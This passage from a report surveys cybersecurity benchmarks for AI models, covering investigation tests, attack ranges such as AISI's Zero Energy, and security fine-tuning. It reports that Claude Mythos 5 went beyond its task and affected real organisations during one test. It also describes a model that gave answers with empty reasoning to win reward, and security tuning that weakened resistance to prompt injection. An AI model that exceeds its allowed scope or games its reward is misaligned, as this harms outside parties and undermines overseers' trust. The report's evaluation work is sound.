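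An agent can take up to 25 steps. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer gets partial credit if it contains a finding from the path to the solution: 0.4 for the last finding before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582, while GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Because the averages include partial credit, Opus answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly. Its scores on individual attacks ranged from 0.491 on a long intrusion that began with a phishing link to 0.825 on the email takeover.

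Across models, the average score correlated strongly (0.86) with the share of database queries that ran successfully. Much of the difficulty was therefore in learning the layout of an unfamiliar database and writing valid queries, which is part of the job but not specific to security. The agents also depended on alerts that other software had already raised. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they left only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. Some of that rise was built in, because the questions came from the alerts. But if existing tools missed an attack, the agent would have only the raw records to work with, which is the harder situation.

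Every question in the test has an answer somewhere in the attack, so the agent never has to conclude that the starting alert was harmless. The score therefore doesn't measure false alarms. A model could score well and still waste a security operations centre's time by treating every harmless alert as the start of an intrusion.

### Reading malware reports and threat intelligence

Investigators also have to work out what a malicious program did and what a report about an attacker implies for their own organisation. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested both tasks with multiple-choice questions. Unlike the questions in the knowledge tests, these come with a long technical document that the model has to interpret.

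For the malware part, the researchers ran real malicious programs on an isolated computer and recorded their behavior in reports, including which processes started and what network connections the programs made. Some reports exceeded 128,000 tokens, more than several of the models could read at once, but shortening them made little difference to the scores. A Llama model wrote 609 questions about the reports, and security experts checked and edited each question. The other part has 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports, which the models received as page images.

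A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. The models scored between 23% and 34% on the malware questions, where random guessing would have scored 0.63%. They scored between 43% and 53% on the threat intelligence questions, where guessing would have scored 1.7%. Their threat intelligence scores were 5–10 percentage points higher when they received the reports as text.

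All-or-nothing marking makes these scores understate how well the models judge individual options. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10), slightly above the best malware score. An analyst who found most of the relevant signs would often be of some use, but would score the same as one who found none. Strict marking is reasonable for some questions, because a single wrong conclusion about what a program did can send a response team to the wrong machines.

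Deason and colleagues were surprised that models trained to reason at length before answering lacked the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. They suggest that those models had not practised reasoning about security evidence. Deason and colleagues finished their tests before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out, so the finding may not hold for later models. Wu and colleagues, who included newer models in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, saw reasoning models improve quickly.

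Every program in the malware part was malicious, so it also doesn't test whether a model would recognise a harmless one. Deason and colleagues warn against using any of the scores to predict accuracy at work, because an organisation's own records and likely attackers may differ considerably from those in the test. They recommend using the test to compare models and advise organisations to build further tests from their own data.

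### Attack, investigation and repair in one test

Cisco released a benchmark on 2 December 2026 that tests the same models on several kinds of security work. It contains 1,294 tasks, and Cisco has published results for 28 models (Yang and Karbasi, 2026, *Sec-ACE*). In each task, an agent works in an isolated environment with files or running services until it submits an answer, gives up or reaches its resource limit.

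Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the size of each part and the leading scores:

| Kind of work | Material | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 850 contest tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploiting practice systems | 229 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating incidents | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
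| Repairing vulnerabilities | 178 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber led in both kinds of attack, while Anthropic's models led in investigation and repair. These results don't show that attacking and defending are separate skills, because the attack ranking leaves out most of the strongest investigators. Yang and Karbasi report that ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because their providers refused such tasks or don't offer the models for them. Those ten models have seven of the eight best scores in investigation, and some of them might have done well at attacking too. Still, the leader of the attack ranking may not be a security team's best choice for investigations.

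Cisco also grades the parts differently. A program can check a hidden string or an investigator's answer against a key. For repairs, another language model compares the patch with the official description of the vulnerability and judges whether the problem is fixed. This model may accept a patch that only looks right, so Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works on the patched code and whether the project's own tests pass. Those checks are better evidence where they are available. The agent works inside the vulnerable project, so it has the surrounding code that the single-function tests left out.

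Price was a poor guide to performance, at least in the contest tasks. Antipov reports average costs from 6 cents to $3.84 per task. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than any of the three most expensive models. Cost also matters in investigations, since each database query or lookup uses part of the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* therefore compares models at fixed levels of spending, on both attack and investigation tasks, instead of reporting only the best result each can reach.

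The investigation average of 76.6% also covers tasks of uneven difficulty. According to Antipov, even the best models answered only 64.3% of questions correctly on threat hunting in Windows records, the search for intruders that no alert has revealed. A test question makes this job somewhat easier by suggesting what kind of thing to look for.

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents a database of raw Windows event records, with no questions or hints, and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. The benchmark uses 106 real attack procedures, which cover 12 of attackers' broad aims, such as gaining access or stealing passwords. An agent has to separate the attack from ordinary activity by itself, and any harmless event it reports is a false alarm. The leading models of April 2026 did poorly, and Chona and colleagues judged them unready for use in a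 security operations centre.

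## Tests in which the model attacks a practice system

Attacks are easier to grade than investigations because a simple program can check whether an agent has obtained a file it should not have been able to reach. Researchers have built such tests at scales ranging from a single contest puzzle to a simulated company. Language models struggled with the puzzles in 2024 but were taking over simulated companies by the end of 2026.

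### How an agent test runs

The tester first builds a target, usually one or more virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on a closed network. The agent gets another machine to work from and a goal in plain words, but isn't told how to achieve it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's machine in the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a version of Linux that comes with security-testing software, and the testers add a few more tools.

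The scaffold runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the text the model sees before it writes the next one. In a long run, this text becomes longer than the model can read at once, so the scaffold condenses the older parts. The run ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches its token limit. AISI has allowed as few as 2.5 million tokens on short tasks and as many as 100 million on its ranges.

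A program can usually check whether the attack succeeded. In capture the flag, the program compares the agent's answer with the hidden string, which is normally too long to guess. A test can also give credit for partial progress. AISI groups the 32 steps of its simulated attack "The Last Ones" into nine milestones, so it can compare models that never reach the end.

The closed network protects outsiders as well as the test. AISI used to leave internet access on during its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of one such test, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI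 and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because it picks its words partly at random and an early choice can send the whole run in a different direction. Testers therefore repeat each task. If a model has a chance *p* of success in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* runs is

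1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 runs, which suggests a success probability of about 0.3 per run. Over five runs, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, while its chance of succeeding every time would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the test allowed and whether one success was enough.

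The formula can mislead when a score averages over many tasks. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks on its first try. If it had a 30% chance on each task, it would solve about 83 of them at least once in five tries at each. But if it always solves the same 30 and never the others, it will still solve only 30. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

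Which figure matters depends on the user. An attacker who loses nothing by failing needs only one success, which at *p* = 0.3 takes a little over three runs on average. A company that wants an agent to test every new version of its software needs the agent to work each time, or has to pay for repeated runs.

### Contest tasks

Capture-the-flag contests gave researchers a ready supply of tasks. A team at Stanford University chose 40 from four contests for Cybench, released in 2024. Contest organisers record when each team finishes a task, so Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The Stanford team also divided tasks into subtasks, which are intermediate questions with known answers, to measure how far an agent got when it didn't find the flag.

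On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks without subtasks to guide it, the highest share of any model tested. No model working without that guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. NYU CTF Bench contains 200 tasks from a student contest that New York University runs. EnIGMA, one of the strongest agents of 2024, solved 13.5% of them.

By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting about 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. It counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. That rule is generous, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 96% of tasks. The score therefore can't be compared directly with the 28% that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 in 2025, which also came from a different scaffold.

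The AI Security Institute (AISI) averages over its runs instead, and its results also show a steep rise. In the spring of 2026, its suite contained 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI says that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt, even when limited to only 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. It concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that such models were at the limit of what the suite could measure.

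Saturated benchmarks, on which models score close to the maximum, can hide real differences between models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were saturated. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the scores on those benchmarks barely showed it. Larger and newer collections, such as the contest tasks in Cisco's benchmark, still leave some room for higher scores.

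Contest tasks are also artificial in ways that help the agent. It knows from the start that there is a flaw to find, because an author planted one and made sure that somebody can exploit it. The author also left out most of the irrelevant code that would surround a flaw in a real product.

### Real software

CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, takes its 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 real open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the project's code from before the flaw was fixed, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A program then runs both the old and fixed versions on this input, and the agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't. This rules out inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason.

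In CyberGym's first published results, the best combination of model and scaffold reproduced 11.9% of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April. These scores are better evidence about real code than contest scores are, but the agent is given a description of the kind of flaw to look for. CyberGym therefore mainly measures whether a model can demonstrate a known vulnerability, a job that often follows a public security warning and is easier than finding an unknown vulnerability.

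Irregular's FrontierCyber removes most of that help. It sets 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent receives a security goal that a program can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route beforehand. Some challenges need a known vulnerability to work in a realistic configuration, and others need a new one. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty and ran both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on them:

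| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The predictions were only partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so the labels are a rough guide, and the overall rise from 34 to 86 is more informative than the results for any one group. The Elite result is clearer, because both models failed every challenge in that group but solved some in each of the others.

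A test without planted flaws also has no known maximum score. When an agent fails, it may have missed a vulnerability, or there may have been none that anyone could find in the time allowed. A score of 38% could therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks. Successes, however, are harder to attribute to memorisation. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days while attempting the challenges, including one in a widely used database system and one on an up-to-date mobile device. It can't have memorised published solutions to these vulnerabilities, because there were none.

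Some of the successes were easier than an attack on an ordinary user would be. In an evaluation that Irregular ran with OpenAI, the model's developer, GPT-6 Astra took control of part of a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the protective layer that normally contains such a break-in. A real attacker would have needed a second vulnerability to get through that layer. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but had not managed to attack fully hardened targets.

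### A private test with low scores

BB Arena is a useful check on the impression that models now solve nearly everything. It consists of 100 practice websites and web services, called labs, built from its operators' own security research. The labs are private, so models can't have trained on them, and the agent gets no source code or hints. To solve a lab, the agent must prove that it completed all four stages, from the first break-in to the end of a chain of steps. A stage counts only if the lab's checking program detected the action and the agent's record contains a proof specific to that copy of the lab.

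In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Claude Opus 5 had the best score in November 2026, solving 22 of 100 labs. xAI's Grok 4.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21, so the order of the top three could easily be luck. Each model had a first attempt at every lab and then a retry.

Opus 5 often found a way to begin an attack but failed to finish it, so most of the stages it missed came after the first break. It proved 178 of the 400 stages. Its 22 complete solutions account for 88 of these, and the other 90 are spread over the remaining 78 labs, slightly more than one per lab. This is the same weakness seen earlier in attacks with many steps, though on a much smaller scale.

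However, the ranking includes no Astra, Fable, Mythos or Gemini models, which did best in other tests. BB Arena also left 11 configurations unranked because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. The 20 ranked configurations mostly did the work without refusing and ran under their developers' normal safeguards, so the top score is not the highest that current models could reach.

The runs were also short. Opus 5 spent an average of about 24 minutes and 7 million tokens per lab, while AISI allows 100 million tokens in a range. GPT-6 Sol solved five labs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 12, but GPT-6 Sol spent only about six minutes per lab and used little more than a third as many tokens. It may have given up early, which would be a weakness in practice but would make its score a less reliable measure of what it can do.

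BB Arena's results are more encouraging on cost than on ability. Running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the whole test cost $33, or $1.59 per solved lab. Opus 5 solved one more lab but cost $923, or about $42 per solved lab. A user who could tell good results from bad might do better to run the cheaper model many times.

The site calls itself independent, but it also offers practice labs as training data for AI, which gives its operators a commercial reason to show that models still have much to learn. The labs are also private, so outsiders can't check them for errors or unreasonable requirements. Even so, strong general models, including one released in 2026, failed at least 78 of 100 web tasks under these conditions. A user of an ordinary model with ordinary safeguards and a short time limit should expect results closer to these than to the ones below.

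### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Tests with a single target leave out much of what makes an attack on an organisation difficult. An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network, gain control of one machine after another, and remember what it learned hours earlier. The Last Ones tests these abilities in a simulated company, which has about 20 machines on four connected networks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agent's goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database.

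AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not solve it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial controls. The table gives the complete solutions AISI has reported on these two ranges and on Zero Energy, a harder range it built later. A dash means no result was reported.

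| Results reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | unsolved | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 | – | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed |
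| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of reliability. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The increase from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck. The newer version also completed the Cooling Tower range, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

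A small improvement at each step could explain the difference. The 32 steps of The Last Ones surely vary in difficulty, but if they were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would correspond to a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance to about 98.4%. Before any model had finished, AISI could measure progress by the number of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 16.

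Success on short tasks doesn't carry over fully to the ranges. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, the strongest model at the time that anyone could download. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but on the ranges it performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was therefore a few months further behind the leading models on the ranges, which fits the idea that long attacks require something that short tasks don't.

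Both ranges made the work easier in important ways. Their networks were small and had no defenders, the agent started with access to the network, and the designers had left a route to the goal. An agent that solved them showed that it could find and follow a long path when it knew, or could reasonably assume, that one existed.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, removes that last advantage because its designers planted no route to the goal. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

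The company's network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a machine reserved for administrators, and software on the computers that automatically looks for and blocks malicious activity (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part. It received only this goal and had no login details for the company's systems.

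AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the computing equipment cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. The institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

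| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20. The runs all took place on the same network, though, so we can't infer from them how often the model would succeed on a different one.

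Headlines have mostly featured GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The medians are a better guide to a typical run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compare those five hours with the five months people spent building the range, rather than with the time people would need to attack it. AISI has not published times for human attackers on Zero Energy that would allow a fair comparison.

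The models' methods may matter as much as their success rate. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Designers usually plant weaknesses that security people already know, so a model can succeed by recognising them. Recognition explains the models' success on Zero Energy much less well.

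A mistake in the network's configuration nevertheless made the test easier than the institute intended. It let the models reach internal systems that they should have reached only after breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models in effect started with a foothold inside the network, so the results mainly concern what happens after the first break-in. In the next version, the institute plans to run separate tests that start outside the network and with a foothold.

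Other features of the range also helped. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. Thesis9 notes that a larger network gives an attacker more possible ways in but also more to search through. Most real organisations now rely on cloud services to control who can log in.

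AISI also tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies at release, which are meant to make a model refuse or limit help with attacks. This is appropriate for measuring a model's abilities, but not for predicting what a member of the public could get it to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk security work and extra vetting for users who want fewer restrictions.

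The models had no internet access and no human expert to guide them, which held them back. A better scaffold or a larger budget might also have improved the results, so AISI describes them as a lower bound. Because no expert helped, the results may greatly underestimate what a skilled person could do with such a model.

### How far this answers the doubt

The Astra models are general-purpose language models, and the task was specialised, long and unfamiliar. The model still finished every time, so it must have recovered from the errors it made along the way. This contradicts the argument that small errors must add up over many steps, so that such a model would rarely finish. For this kind of attack, it is no longer reasonable to doubt that a general-purpose model can do the work. The median cost of $168 also removes much of the doubt about whether it would use too many resources, at least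 for an organisation that can use the model without its safeguards.

The Zero Energy result is compatible with Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could not attack fully hardened targets, because the two tests require different things. A FrontierCyber challenge concentrates on a particular product, whose makers may have spent years removing its flaws. A company network combines many products and settings, and an intruder can look for a weakness in the combination. Zero Energy followed many good practices, but one team built it in five months. A model may well be able to get through such a network and still fail against the best-protected individual products.

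This difference also appears in OpenAI's rule for classifying its models. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the Critical rating, and they bear mostly on the second condition. The zero-days in Irregular's results give some support to the first, but the empty Elite group counts against it.

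The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The comparison with April supports the phrase "major step change", because eight months earlier the leading model still failed more often than not on a weakly protected network with a route deliberately built in for attackers. The difference can't be quantified, since AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is, and it has not yet reported results on Zero Energy for other companies' models.

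### Attacks that nobody is watching

No one tried to stop the attack in any of these networks. Zero Energy had automatic protective software, but no security operations centre and no person or AI system responding to alerts. A model could therefore keep trying things for 15 hours, no matter how many conspicuous mistakes it made.

Defenders would make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If the model from the earlier example succeeds in 30% of its runs, and each failed run has a 50% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out, its chance of succeeding within five runs would fall from 83% to about 46%. The Astra models didn't need repeated runs, but each of their runs probably included many failed commands. If a run involves 500 actions that someone might notice, and defenders notice and act on one in 1,000, the attacker has about a 61% chance of getting through undisturbed. If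 they act on one in 100, the chance is under 1%. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend heavily on the organisation.

It is unclear which rate is more realistic. The analysts at the supercomputing centre in Illinois faced at least 24,000 alerts a day, and Target's staff did not act on a correct alarm. An intruder who finishes overnight may be gone before anyone reads the relevant alert. But an agent that experiments on protected systems probably behaves quite unlike an ordinary employee, which should make it easier to detect. A model might learn to be more careful if the test penalised it for causing alerts.

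Limited evidence suggests that defenders reduce attackers' success. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, the company behind the alias1 model, reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender began closing off connections and changing rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes this kind of defence, and its experiment did not use Zero Energy. Irregular's tests include tasks on evasion, which means avoiding detection or protective controls. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these tasks, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but improved in every other part of the evaluation. If this holds more widely, models have recently become much better at breaking in but not much better at staying hidden.

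The lack of defenders in these tests is probably the largest gap in the evidence about the danger from attackers, because the organisations with the most to lose tend to have people watching their networks. An undefended range is more realistic for the many smaller organisations that have nobody watching. The gap matters less for judging whether a model could do authorised penetration testing, because the owner has agreed to the test and often nobody tries to interrupt it.

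However, penetration testers have other duties that these ranges don't score. They have to stay within the agreed limits and avoid damaging systems in use. Their client also needs to know about as many weaknesses as possible, whereas an agent in Zero Energy could stop once it had found one way to the goal.

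## Ways of making a model better at security tasks

The surest way to get a higher score on a security test has been to wait for a newer model. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved. People can also improve an existing model by giving it better instructions or documents, training it further on security material, connecting it to better tools, or letting it work for longer. Each method has raised scores in published tests, though by very different amounts.

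### Instructions and looked-up documents

Changing the prompt takes the fewest resources because the model itself stays the same. An early example is aCTIon, a tool that extracts information from threat reports. Security companies write these reports in ordinary prose, and analysts have to turn them into structured records before other programs can use the information. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) reports that the best earlier tools had an F1 score of at most 60% when picking out items such as the attacker's name. aCTIon uses GPT-3.5 instead, and Habibzadeh and colleagues describe its method as querying the model in two steps. The developers wanted the model to replace the people in their organisation who extracted the information, while a second group kept reviewing the results, so the work saved depends on how much the reviewers have to correct.

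Analysts label reports using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Prompting suits this task because the catalogue's maintainers continually update it. Habibzadeh and colleagues point out that a model trained on the old labels would need a large new set of hand-labelled examples to keep up. A prompt only has to be updated with the new definitions.

Giving a model documents can help much more than rewording the request. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn a request in plain English into the exact command for one of 1,642 security programs. Across 24 configurations of openly available models, an average of 22.3% of commands were entirely correct. Providing a list of 20 candidate programs, including the correct one, raised this only to 28.3%, even though the models then chose the right program 95.2% of the time. Adding the manuals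 for those 20 programs raised it to 73.1%. The models had mostly lacked the details of how each program works, which are hard to remember.

The gain would be smaller in practice, because the researchers made sure that the right manual was always among the 20. Retrieval, the automatic search for documents to add to a prompt, sometimes fails to find the right one. If it found the right manual 80% of the time and the models otherwise scored the same as they did without one, the average would be about 63% (0.8 × 73.1 + 0.2 × 22.3).

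Retrieval has also helped with contest tasks. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) mentions CRAKEN, an agent that did better on NYU CTF Bench by looking up write-ups of such tasks. This gain is harder to interpret than one from a manual, because the agent may have learned a method from a write-up of a similar task or found the answer in a write-up of the same task.

### Further training

Developers can train a model further in several ways. In further pre-training, the model continues to predict missing words, now in security documents, which should add to its knowledge of security. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good replies, which mainly teaches it how to respond. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for correct answers.

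Changing every parameter of a model (the numbers it learned in training) takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The parameters are mostly arranged in large grids called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 parameters. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, the correction contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% as many. The number 16 is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more memory.

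HackMentor, from 2023, was one of the first language models tuned for security in this way. Its developers reported that it did 10–25% better than the general models they started from. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) reports that HackMentor was trained on 14,000 instructions and 30,000 conversations. The starting models of that time knew little about security, so they had a lot of room to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the same training would improve a 2026 model.

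### Two specialised models from January 2026

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a model that Cisco built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Cisco trained it first on 8 billion tokens of security text, then on about two million written examples, a little over a quarter of which concerned security, and finally with reinforcement learning. The table compares it with Meta's general version of Llama, another general model of the same size, and the much larger GPT-5.

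| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a vulnerability's type | 53.1% | 75.3% | 54.2% | 72.8% |
| The same, with newer vulnerabilities | 47.3% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| Threat questions needing several steps | 33.5% | 41.1% | 39.5% | 64.3% |
| CyberMetric, 2,000 questions | 85.1% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| SecBench | 74.9% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 88.8% |

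In the first two tests, the model reads a description of a known vulnerability and names its type from the Common Weakness Enumeration. The small specialised model matched or slightly beat GPT-5, and the newer vulnerabilities make it unlikely that it had just memorised the answers. But on general security knowledge it did slightly worse than the ordinary Llama and clearly worse than Qwen3-8B. The training seems to have made it very good at this particular task without improving its general knowledge. Naming a vulnerability's type from a description is also much easier than finding a vulnerability.

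Reinforcement learning accounted for 5.8 points of the gain on the first test. Cisco wanted the model to write out its reasoning so that analysts could check it, but training rewarded only the final answer. At one stage the model gave correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". The researchers fixed this by penalising reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty gives analysts some reasoning to read, but doesn't ensure that the model's answer depends on it.

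The other model, RedSage, also has 8 billion parameters. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (*RedSage*, 2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 11.7 billion tokens of web text, mostly about security, with general text mixed in to keep it from getting worse at other subjects. They added a smaller collection of manuals, tutorials and reference works, and had language models turn part of it into 266,000 practice conversations. The pre-training alone ran on 32 graphics processors.

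Across nine existing security tests, RedSage averaged 81.3%, compared with 75.7% for the standard Qwen3-8B, 82.3% for the larger Qwen3-32B and 86.3% for GPT-5. RedSage therefore provides most of the benefit of a model four times the size, which matters to anyone who has to run a model on their own hardware.

The gain of 5.6 points over Qwen3-8B probably overstates what the security text contributed. The two models had different instruction tuning, and the developers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. Before instruction tuning, the gain was 3.75 points, and about 3 of those came from two of the nine tests. One was the vulnerability-naming test on which Cisco's model did well, and the other has models judge whether statements about newly described vulnerabilities are true.

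LoRA later produced a larger gain on a narrower task. Li and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on RedSage, trained that model on 3,504 requests from KaliBench with a single graphics processor. The share of commands it got exactly right without manuals rose from 19.7% to 32.2%, close to the 33.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model with 685 billion parameters. The test requests were new but similar to the training requests, and often involved the same programs, so this is evidence about learning to write commands, not about security work in general.

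### The effect of security training on safety

Security training can also weaken a model's safeguards. ElZemity and colleagues trained seven open models on a set of 54,928 instructions and responses, which deliberately included malicious material. They tested the models for ten kinds of weakness listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. Every model scored lower in every category after the training. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B's resistance to prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input), which fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

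The same training raised this model's score on the full CyberMetric set from 71.3% to 88.5%. A company choosing a model by this score would therefore have picked the version that was much easier to manipulate. That would be a serious problem in a security operations centre, where attackers can write some of what the model reads. Some of the improvement on CyberMetric may also be superficial. Phi-3-mini, for example, may have risen from 4.8% to 19.2% only because it replied in the required format more often.

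It is unclear how much of the safety loss came from the malicious examples, because ElZemity and colleagues did not train a second set of models on the harmless examples alone. The training was also fairly intensive, with ten passes through the data. The results show that security tuning can make a model less safe, but not that it always does.

Cisco's results suggest that some of the damage is avoidable. Yang and colleagues gave their model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. With no standing instructions, it handled 54% of them safely, compared with 63% for the ordinary Llama. Adding standing instructions about safety raised their model's score to 93%, and adding a separate filter as well raised it to 98%. However, HarmBench mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model can pass it and still obey instructions hidden in a log file. Anyone who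 can download the model can also remove the instructions and the filter.

### Better tools and scaffolds

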